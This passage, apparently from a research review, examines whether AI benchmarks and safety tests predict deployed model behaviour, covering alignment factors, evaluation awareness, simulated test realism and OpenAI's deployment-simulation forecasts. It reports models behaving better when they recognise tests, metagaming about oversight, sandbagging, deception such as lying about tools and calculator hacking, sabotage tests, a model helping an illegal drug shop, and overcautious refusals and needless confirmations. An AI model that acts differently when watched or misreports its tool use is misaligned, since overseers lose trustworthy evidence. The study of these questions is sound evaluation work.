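| Indirect Requests | about 64 | Whether a remark is really a request | Macro-F1 only |
| TimeDial | 60 | Which time expression fits a dialogue | Yes, on accuracy, the only measure used |
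| SARC7 | about 100 | What kind of sarcasm a speaker is using | No |
| CEI | 31 | What a speaker feels | No |

Adding commonsense scores to the forecast of False Beliefs accuracy raised R² by 0.77, to 0.48. R² without them was therefore about −0.28, worse than predicting the average, so much of the gain came from correcting a bad forecast. For TRIP, R² rose from about 0.04 to 0.45.

These gains can be consistent with the partial correlations because the two methods treat model families differently. The partial correlations remove average differences between families. The forecasts do not include family as a predictor, so they can use those differences. Commonsense scores might therefore show that one family is generally better than another at TRIP without showing which model within a family is best. That would still help someone judging a model from a new family.

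Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP correlated most with benchmark scores because, as in the benchmarks, the model has to pick the option that fits a described situation. Overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks from their own labelled domain, such as social or physical reasoning, than with tasks from other domains.

Some of the failures may come from the tasks themselves. If a model gets half of the 31 CEI items right, its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so even a perfect benchmark could not predict that score closely. The newest models date from 2024, and nine of the 23 had no instruction training, so the results may not hold for current commercial models. The study scored every test by the probabilities a model assigned to the listed options. Predicting what a model writes in a conversation would be harder, because the answer format would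 change too.

### One unfamiliar test set and another

Researchers who suspect that a model is using a shortcut often test it on questions from another source, and if it does well, they may conclude that it has learned the skill. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that do well on one unfamiliar test set also do well on others.

Researchers trained models from the OPT and OLMo2 families to do natural language inference, using 32 to 128 examples from one data set. At intervals during training, they measured accuracy on that data set and seven others. One group of OPT models with 30 billion parameters reached 86.0% on one of the other data sets but 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. A researcher who tested only on the first would have concluded that the training generalised well.

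Accuracy on unfamiliar test sets tends to rise as a model gets better at the original task, so scores on any two of them will usually correlate. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect with partial correlations. For each unfamiliar test set *d* and each point in training *t*, they calculated

*e*(*d*, *t*) = measured accuracy on *d* − accuracy expected from performance on the original data set

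Suppose we expect a model that scores 80% on the original data set to score 60% on test set A and 65% on test set B. If it scores 66% on A and 61% on B, the prediction errors are +6 and −4 points. The partial correlation between A and B shows whether such errors tend to have the same sign throughout training.

Two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations. The version that Boglioni and colleagues published in 2026 added a third model family, SmolLM, and also found no consistent pattern. A developer therefore can't assume that two test sets that agreed for an old model will agree for a new one.

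This result is about how scores change during training, which is a harder test than comparing finished models. A large model may beat a small one on all eight data sets even if its own scores on them don't rise and fall together during training. Successive measurements in one training run tend to be similar, and each set-up had only three runs, so some of the strong correlations, positive or negative, may be due to chance. The study covered only natural language inference and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

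### One general score or several

The insurance company might turn to benchmarks that imitate paid work, expecting them to measure something that academic questions miss. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined four such benchmarks on a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. They include GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a computer's command line. The main analysis used 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning or effort setting) that had scores on all twelve of the leaderboard's benchmarks in July 2026.

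Zhu used two tests of whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. For the *structural* test, Zhu used factor analysis to look for a small number of unobserved quantities, or factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. If the economic benchmarks measured a separate ability, they should have formed their own factor, but they did not. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and only one factor was strong enough to keep under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

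The predictive test hid one benchmark at a time and forecast its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. Across the four economic benchmarks, the average gave an R² of 0.77 and the three factors gave 0.81. This gain was small but statistically reliable overall and for three of the four benchmarks.

The two tests give different results because they use different standards. A factor passes the structural test only if it explains more variation than factors found in random data of the same size. With 96 configurations, a second factor needed a strength of 1.57 to pass, and the strongest candidate reached 0.91. To pass the predictive test, extra factors only have to reduce forecast error reliably, so a pattern too weak to count as a separate factor can still improve a forecast.

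Neither test shows that the economic benchmarks contain unique information. The three factors also improved the average forecast for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra pattern extends across the whole leaderboard. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in the data and could help predict it. The advantage appeared with linear forecasting methods, which had the smallest errors, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

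Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. A general score may therefore separate models from different years much better than models released in the same month, as was true of some of the tests that Anand studied. Zhu's estimate of how much of the leading factor's dominance came from release date was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Both of Zhu's tests also stay within the leaderboard, so they can't show whether its scores predict how well a model handles real insurance claims. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that evaluations of agents should be judged by whether they predict performance outside the test. It defines predictive validity as the correlation between models' ranks on the tested tasks and their ranks on tasks outside the test. It proposes checking this correlation on held-out tasks, across different subsets of tasks and under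 adversarial conditions, then using the result instead of the average score to decide which evaluations to trust. It is a position paper, and it lists what still has to be demonstrated for its proposal.

### What a general alignment score says about one model

If a few general factors explain most capability scores, the same might be true of alignment (how far models behave as people intend). An evaluator could then test a few behaviours and infer the rest. Petrova and Burden (2026) present evidence for a general alignment factor in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, privacy protection and acceptance of correction. Many scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, for example, a user claims expertise to get a flawed business plan approved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5,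 and its scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings on a sample of 50 scenarios.

Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. 95.3% of the correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive, and their average was 0.54. A single component explained 60.2% of the variation, compared with 7.8% for the next. The main exception was self-preservation, which was slightly negatively related to this component. Petrova and Burden suggest that a general alignment score might predict how a model will do on untested behaviours.

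The published figures give a rough idea of how accurate such forecasts could be. If a behaviour correlates at *r* with the predictor, the typical error of a linear forecast is √(1 − *r*²) times the error from predicting the average score for every model.

| Predictor and behaviour | Correlation | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour, used to predict another with an average correlation | 0.54 | 84% |
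| General component, typical behaviour | about 0.78 | 63% |
| General component, strategic deception | 0.96 | 27% |
| General component, sandbagging (hiding abilities) | 0.23 | 97% |

The typical correlation of 0.78 is the square root of 0.602, the share of variation that the component explains. Knowing a model's general score would therefore cut the prediction error by more than a third for a typical behaviour, by nearly three quarters for strategic deception, and hardly at all for sandbagging. For an untested behaviour, an evaluator would not know which of these cases applied. These figures are also optimistic, because the component was calculated from the same scores it is meant to predict, and from fewer models than behaviours.

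A correlation across models can support a forecast for one model if that model resembles the others and the behaviour is closely related to the overall score. It is weaker evidence about the model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 4.66, but it scored 4.88 on safety and only 4.03 on robustness to adversarial inputs. An evaluator could have guessed that robustness would be its weak point from the other models' results, since robustness was the lowest category for 14 of the 24 models, but not from its overall score.

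The correlation also can't show whether changing one behaviour will change another. Suppose some companies train their models on both honesty and privacy, while others neglect both. The two behaviours will correlate across models even if training on honesty does nothing for privacy. If a company that had neglected both then trained only on honesty, its model would become more honest but have the same privacy problems. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their general factor could come from developers applying similar training to many behaviours.

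General capability explains part of the general alignment factor. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks, that score had a correlation of 0.72 with the alignment factor, so an evaluator could predict about 52% of the variation in the factor from a published capability score.

The general factor may also come partly from the shared scoring method. Petrova and Burden used one scoring system and one judge for all 37 behaviours, so anything that judge favours in a response would raise a model's scores on all of them. Desai and colleagues found weak agreement between safety benchmarks that came from many teams and used different tasks and scoring methods. Benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. The two studies also differ in their models and behaviours, so comparing them can't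 show how much of the general factor comes from the shared method. A forecast on safety tests written and scored by other people would be better evidence, particularly for models whose developers were not in the original sample.

### Predicting success from what a question demands

The studies above treat a benchmark as one score, but an average of 80% on a mathematics benchmark isn't enough to predict which questions a model will get wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) predicts success on individual questions instead. It rates what each question requires, so that results on old questions can inform forecasts for new ones. Its findings are the strongest evidence here that test results can carry over to new tasks.

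Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales, most of them for abilities such as logical reasoning or for areas of knowledge such as natural science. Each runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or above. Two cover other sources of difficulty. *Atypicality* rates how unlikely the question is to have appeared in sources such as textbooks and websites, which helps separate skill from memorisation. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. For example, ten easy sums that all have to be right are harder than one, although each requires the same arithmetic. A separate figure measures how hard the answer is to guess.

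GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people. The ratings showed that some benchmarks measure abilities beyond those they are meant to test. For example, a civil service examination described as a test of logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a low score could have several causes.

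The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's abilities one scale at a time. For natural science knowledge, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was rated higher, and plotted each model's success rate at each level. A model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B's ability was 4.3, so it should usually succeed on questions at level 3 and usually fail on those well above level 5, provided that their other demands don't exceed its abilities. Its average accuracy on these questions was 62%. Adding many more level-5 questions would have pushed that average below 40% without changing the ability estimate.

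To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program, called an assessor, for each model. The assessor learns from the demand ratings of past questions and the model's results on them, then estimates the model's probability of success on a new question. They compared it with two assessors that used the text of the question instead. One used numerical summaries of the words, and the other was a fine-tuned language model.

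The table gives two averages for each assessor, weighted towards the more accurate models. The first is the AUROC, the probability that the assessor gives a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.50. The second, in brackets, is the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, so lower is better.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Fine-tuned language model |
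|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned language model separated successes from failures as well as the demand ratings did, but the ratings' advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. The word summaries did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because they had picked up features of particular benchmarks that no longer predicted success. An assessor can therefore learn shortcuts, just as the models whose performance it predicts can.

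An AUROC of 0.75 means that when the assessor compares a right answer with a wrong one, it ranks them in the wrong order one time in four. It also predicted some models' results better than others'. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1, the most accurate model in the study, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker forecasts for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's models are even stronger, so the same questions would provide less information about where they fail. The researchers propose adding harder questions and extending the scales beyond level 5.

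Before handing over any claims, the insurance company could use this method to rate a sample of them on the scales and compare the ratings with each candidate model's abilities. If most claims needed legal knowledge at level 4 and a model's legal knowledge was at level 2, the company could rule that model out. The forecasts would be less certain if the claims combined demands that rarely occurred together in the original questions, as happened with some of the left-out benchmarks. They also depend on each claim having an answer that can be marked right or wrong.

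Predicting a behaviour such as sycophancy would require scales for features of the conversation, such as how strongly a user insists on a false claim. Zhou and colleagues encourage other researchers to add scales for propensities that matter for safety. Each assessor learns from one model's record, so separate assessors could in principle predict that two models will respond to the same pressure in opposite ways. A general alignment score would miss this difference.

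## How recognising a test can limit what the test predicts

Zhou and colleagues' assessors could predict results on unfamiliar benchmarks, but every question they used came from a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behaves differently in the two, its results can be consistent across any number of tests and still misrepresent how it behaves in ordinary use.

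An invented case shows how large the error could be. A model leaks confidential data in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and in 20% of all others. Evaluators write ten very different tests, and the model recognises each of them 99% of the time, so every test gives a leak rate of about 1.2%. In real use, the model mistakes only 5% of conversations for tests, so it leaks data in about 19% of all conversations. The evaluators could reword the tests, change the answer format or write ten more, and they would still get about 1.2% if the model recognised the new versions as often. Whether the model is being tested or used is part of the context, but it doesn't vary across the ten tests, so variance components estimated from them can't include its effect.

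If the tests resemble real use in every other respect, the error is

rate in use − rate in tests = (*t* − *u*) × (*b* − *a*)

Here *t* is the share of test runs that the model takes for tests, and *u* is the share of real conversations that it takes for tests. The behaviour occurs at rate *a* when the model thinks it is in a test and at rate *b* when it does not. In the example, the error is 0.94 × 19, or about 18 percentage points. The error would be zero if the model suspected a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion did not change its behaviour. It would be negative if the model behaved worse in tests, for example because it took a dangerous scenario for fiction.

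People who say that a model "knows it is being tested" may mean that it can tell a test from real use, that it reasons about being tested while it works, or that recognising a test changes its behaviour. Researchers can measure the first by asking the model to sort transcripts, and the second by reading its reasoning to see how often it mentions being tested unprompted. The third is much harder to measure, because they have to change what the model believes about its situation while keeping everything else the same.

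### What GPT-5.2 could recognise and what it mentioned

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured the first two of these at OpenAI. They collected GPT-5.2 transcripts from ChatGPT conversations and from traditional tests, including a mathematics exam, coding tasks, and the scheming tests introduced by Schoen and colleagues (2025). A separate GPT-5.2 call then classified each transcript as a test or as real use. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how somebody will oversee or score the work.

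| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classified the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning contained metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it got wrong came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

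These detection figures do not show that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the tests. The detector was a separate call that was given a direct question and the whole transcript, whereas the model doing the task was not asked that question and saw only what had happened so far. Even a model that recognises a test may have no reason to do the task differently.

The table also shows that the detector recognised nearly every alignment test, but the model mentioned being tested in at most 26.8% of runs. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted mentions as a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. It treats prompted detection as closer to an upper bound.

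In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction in the internal activity of six open-weight models that separated test prompts from real user prompts. They found one in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, the correlation between this internal signal and the models' statements about being tested never exceeded 0.19. The correlation may have been low partly because at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and partly because all the prompts came from a test, with no real user prompts for comparison.

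### Does recognition change behaviour?

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model brought up testing so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. That decision makes sense if recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues have some evidence that it does, because their monitors judged that awareness and metagaming affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in conversations regenerated from real ones. But the monitors' judgements are based on what the model wrote about its decisions, and the reasons it wrote may not be what caused those decisions.

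*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows that a model can behave differently when it believes it is being tested. The researchers trained a model to show a marker, a harmless behaviour that they could count. The marker became more frequent when a line in the system prompt described the situation as an evaluation, and almost disappeared when a line denied this. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. An evaluator who writes "you are in deployment" to remove suspicion may therefore remove very little of it. Because the marker was trained into this model, the result can't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary models.

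For ordinary models, researchers often use *steering*, which strengthens or suppresses a pattern in the model's internal activity. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a steering experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. This result would be expected if recognising the test had been reducing misbehaviour.

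Another possible explanation is that the suppressed pattern also supports refusal, in which case steering would make the model comply more even if its beliefs about testing had no effect. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this directly in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between reasoning passages that mentioned a test and passages that did not, then held those neurons at their usual non-test level. Mentions of testing, which had appeared in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses, fell to 1.4% or less. In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in responses that did not mention a test.

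Only 4–10% of the fall in refusals came from the missing text about testing. The neurons also fed directly into the model's internal representation of refusal. When Feng and colleagues preserved that part of the neurons' output, about half of the lost refusals came back, though the model still rarely mentioned testing. Someone who saw only the overall fall would greatly overestimate the effect of recognition. Some of the remaining effect may come from unstated recognition, because the intervention also weakened an internal signal of recognition.

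Editing the model's written reasoning avoids this problem because it doesn't alter the model's internal workings. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, first measured how often Qwen3-32B refused 55 harmful requests, chosen because they produced the most talk of testing. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it thought the user was testing its safety. Some of this may reflect the requests themselves, since a blatantly harmful one could prompt both suspicion and refusal. Weighting every request equally reduces the gap between no mention and a safety test from 45 percentage points to 35.

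The overall refusal rate was 44.7%. If the association between mentioning testing and refusing were entirely causal, and the model never mentioned testing in real use, the test would overstate refusals on these requests by about 10 percentage points. The overstatement could be larger if the model also recognised some tests without saying so.

Zhuang and Aranguri took responses that did not mention a test, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a sentence about being tested, and let the model continue. Compliance differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about testing the ability to follow complex instructions and one about testing the ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about the direction, because the sentences about refusal increase compliance in the results section but increase refusals in the discussion. The experiment is therefore evidence that the kind of test mentioned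 in the reasoning affects compliance, but not of which kind makes the model more cautious. It also compared statements about testing only with each other, not with behaviour in real use.

Results also differ between models. According to Zhuang and Aranguri, earlier work by Aranguri and Bloom found that in Kimi K2.5 the sentence about testing was itself the cause of the change in compliance. In Qwen3-32B, 66% of the continuations that started just before such a sentence still mentioned the same kind of test, so deleting the sentence could not isolate its effect. Heidari and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed, with Knecht and colleagues finding a limited effect on behaviour and Aranguri and Bloom finding inflated refusals. These results suggest that stated recognition raises refusals in some open-weight models, and that nobody can yet predict by how much in a new model.

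How often a model mentions being tested may change between versions. Aranguri and Bloom, as summarised by Bharadwaj, found that newer open-weight models mention testing more often. The pattern also appeared between two OLMo models that differed only in the length of one training stage. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern within OLMo 3, where mentions of testing were about equally common after the first two stages of post-training and much more common after reinforcement learning. A test that predicted one version's behaviour in use could therefore predict the next version's less well, even if the test stayed the same.

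### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

Some tests concern situations that rarely arise, so evaluators can't always make them look like ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two causes of recognition. *Task-driven* recognition comes from what the model has to do, such as retraining a model to stop reporting wrongdoing. *Environment-driven* recognition comes from the surroundings, such as a simulated user who talks strangely or a tool that returns implausible results.

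Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. A second model played the user and simulated the tool results. To check the surroundings separately from the tasks, the researchers took logs of AISI staff's work with Claude Code, a coding assistant, summarised each person's requests, and reran the same tasks in the simulator. This produced three sets of transcripts: real tasks in real surroundings, real tasks in simulated surroundings, and sabotage scenarios in simulated surroundings.

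Three Claude models then saw pairs of transcripts and picked the one more likely to come from a test. When both transcripts concerned ordinary tasks, most of the models did slightly worse than chance, though the best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When one transcript was a sabotage scenario, the models usually identified it as the test, often explaining that the situation was more sensitive and high-stakes than the other. The simulator was therefore fairly convincing, but the models could recognise the test from its tasks.

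Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, including GPT-5. How well this result predicts behaviour in real use depends on their argument about task-driven recognition. If the tasks in the test and in use have the same distribution, a task that makes the model suspect a test will do so in both settings, and the test remains a reasonable guide. In the formula above, *t* then equals *u*, so the error is zero even if the model suspects a test every time and behaves better because of it.

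A test that a model often recognises can still predict its behaviour in real use if the model is equally suspicious there. Matching the tasks doesn't ensure this, because suspicion also depends on what else the model has seen. Suppose a model never sabotages research when it suspects a test and does so 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of simulated sabotage scenarios, it sabotages 2% of them. The real rate is also 2% if the model is equally suspicious when a company gives it the same work for real. But if months of routine work on sensitive projects have made it suspect a test only 20% of the time, the real rate is 8%.

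Souly and colleagues' data support part of the argument by showing that the surroundings added little suspicion on ordinary coding tasks. The data can't show how suspicious a model would be of a real opportunity for sabotage, because the staff logs provided no comparable set of real ones. The researchers note that models probably do not yet work in many of the high-stakes situations that such tests imitate. Williams and colleagues come closer to the condition on which the argument depends. They took real conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had GPT-5.2 write a new reply, so the tasks matched real use by construction. All three measures of awareness were then within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations. But almost all of those conversations were ordinary, so this study didn't test rare and dangerous tasks either.

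*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise reports that, in open-weight models, awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. If that holds generally, making the simulator more realistic will do little to reduce recognition in the tests where it is most worrying.

### Comparing simulated tests with real transcripts

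In a September 2026 publication, Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make simulated tests more realistic. They started from Petri, a tool in which one model, the simulator, plays the user and the surroundings for up to 30 turns while another model, the target, responds. In *critique refinement*, a copy of the target criticises each move the simulator is about to make, the simulator revises the move, and the copy chooses the version that looks most like real use.

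To score the result, the researchers showed the target one test transcript and one real transcript and asked it which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the target chose the test. The rate would be 50% if the target could not tell them apart. The table gives the win rates when the simulator worked on four versions of each move and refined each one twice.

| Target | Win rate before | Win rate after | Score for concerning behaviour |
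|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

Every target still recognised most of the tests. Some of the remaining gap comes from the tasks, since the researchers were comparing scenarios about misconduct with ordinary chats and coding sessions. To hold the task fixed, they also re-created 50 real Claude Code sessions from the user's first message and compared each with the original. The best single method still had a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had found near-chance results in a similar comparison, but they used older models, different sessions and a differently worded question. Newer models may be better at spotting a simulation, or this comparison may have been harder.

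Refinement changed the content of the tests as well as their realism, so the last column does not necessarily show how the models really behave. In one scenario, the target model is the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. The original system prompt said so openly, the user asked for a drug outright, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the refined version, the market looked like an ordinary shop and the user wrote like an ordinary customer. Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and returned a ranked list, then stopped a turn later. It may have complied because it no longer suspected a test, or because the harm was harder to see.

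GPT-5.5's score fell for a related reason. Many of its worst results in the original tests came from drastic steps, such as alerting a regulator after a manager had ordered it to stand down. The refined tests rarely put it under that kind of pressure, so it had less reason to take such steps. The tests' adherence to their instructions also fell, from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change in score after refinement can be attributed to realism only if the task has stayed the same.

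### Realism and the accuracy of forecasts

Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their tests with real transcripts for realism, but did not check whether the more realistic tests better predicted misbehaviour in use. They also point out that nobody has validated the model judgments behind the win rates. The same model helped improve each test and then judged it, so a higher score may partly mean that the test had come to match what that model classifies as real use.

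The closest evidence on forecasts comes from Williams and colleagues, who found that differences between the simulated and real environments accounted for most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates. How faithfully a test reproduces the real environment therefore affects the accuracy of forecasts. In a separate experiment with coding agents, they gave a tool simulator the original session, the matching version of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The share of simulated sessions that a GPT-5.4 judge mistook for the real one rose from 11.6% to 49.5%. With the full simulator, rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real internal use. To link realism scores with accuracy, though, the researchers would also have to show that less convincing versions of the simulator produced worse forecasts.

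How real a test looks may not show how well it predicts a model's behaviour. A simulated search tool might return results that no judge could distinguish from real ones, but never time out. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a test with this tool would look real but underestimate how often a model misbehaves. A mathematics exam is obviously a test, but it may still predict a model's accuracy on similar problems elsewhere if the model tries equally hard on both.

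## Whether tests forecast behaviour in real use

A test can look realistic and still forecast poorly, so researchers have to compare its predictions with what the model does after release. Williams and colleagues made that comparison at OpenAI using the replayed conversations described in the previous section, a method they call *Deployment Simulation*. Most of the studies so far used one test to predict another, but Williams and colleagues predicted how often ChatGPT misbehaved in ordinary conversations.

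### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an earlier model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, marks every reply for each behaviour on the list. The share of replies it marks is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
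5. After release, the same grader marks real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

If the grader marks 20 of 100,000 simulated replies as harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The failure rate on a traditional safety test doesn't give such a forecast, because the prompts are chosen for their difficulty. A model that fails 20% of them will fail far less often in ordinary use, but the test doesn't show how much less.

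Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of these came from two weeks of GPT-5.4. The sample included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software, so the forecasts don't cover those.

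For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as inventing the result of a search. The researchers first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their main forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

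### Predicting rises and falls

A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know which problems will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The set covers nine kinds of disallowed content. If a new model fails on more of the prompts than the old one did, the set predicts that misbehaviour will become more common.

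Among these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all tracked behaviours that changed that much, including those without a comparable set of prompts, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

Much of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. No model failed any of the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so that set could not predict a direction, and the researchers counted this as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. When smaller changes are also counted, still without extremism, the simulation was right in 17 of 24 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. It is fair to count the extremism cases as misses,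 because a test that every model passes cannot predict a rise. But for the other eight categories, the published results show only a small advantage for the simulation.

### Predicting the rates themselves

The table gives six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had run a search.

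| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation anticipated that lies about tools would triple, which nobody could have known from GPT-5.2's record. It underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold. The forecast implied a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

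OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. Whether that is good depends on how accurate a forecast could be without the simulation. The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one, and the researchers had committed in advance to testing their forecasts against this assumption.

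The simulation did not pass that test. It was closer than "no change" for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how the test scores errors. If a forecast gives a behaviour probability *p*, and the grader finds *K* cases in *N* replies, the score is

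−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*

Lower scores are better. For rare behaviours, the penalty for being wrong by a given factor is proportional to the behaviour's true rate, so predicting three times the true rate adds about a hundred times as much to the score for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 as for one that occurs three times. The average therefore depends mostly on fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. The test provides no evidence that the simulation beats "no change", and only weak evidence that the two are equally good.

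The simulation's predictions were closer than a prediction of "no change" for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less. The comparison among the 11 favours the simulation, because "no change" is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for every behaviour in that group. Developers also can't use this distinction before release, because they don't yet know which behaviours will fall into which group.

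Williams and colleagues also converted the Challenging Prompts results into forecasts of rates, using the relationship between test results and real use in earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were closer to the actual rates than these were for six of nine behaviours (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected mistakes in the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The corrections made the simulation compare less favourably with both alternatives. The simulation's forecasts from before the release had shown no statistically significant advantage over either alternative.

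News coverage of the study can easily omit these qualifications. The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% figures but omits the comparison with "no change" and the 21-fold error.

### A high correlation without a better forecast

Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, even though the method could not beat a forecast of "no change". Some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and the common ones usually stay common from one model to the next. A forecaster can therefore get a high correlation just by knowing that ChatGPT conceals uncertainty far more often than it praises extremists.

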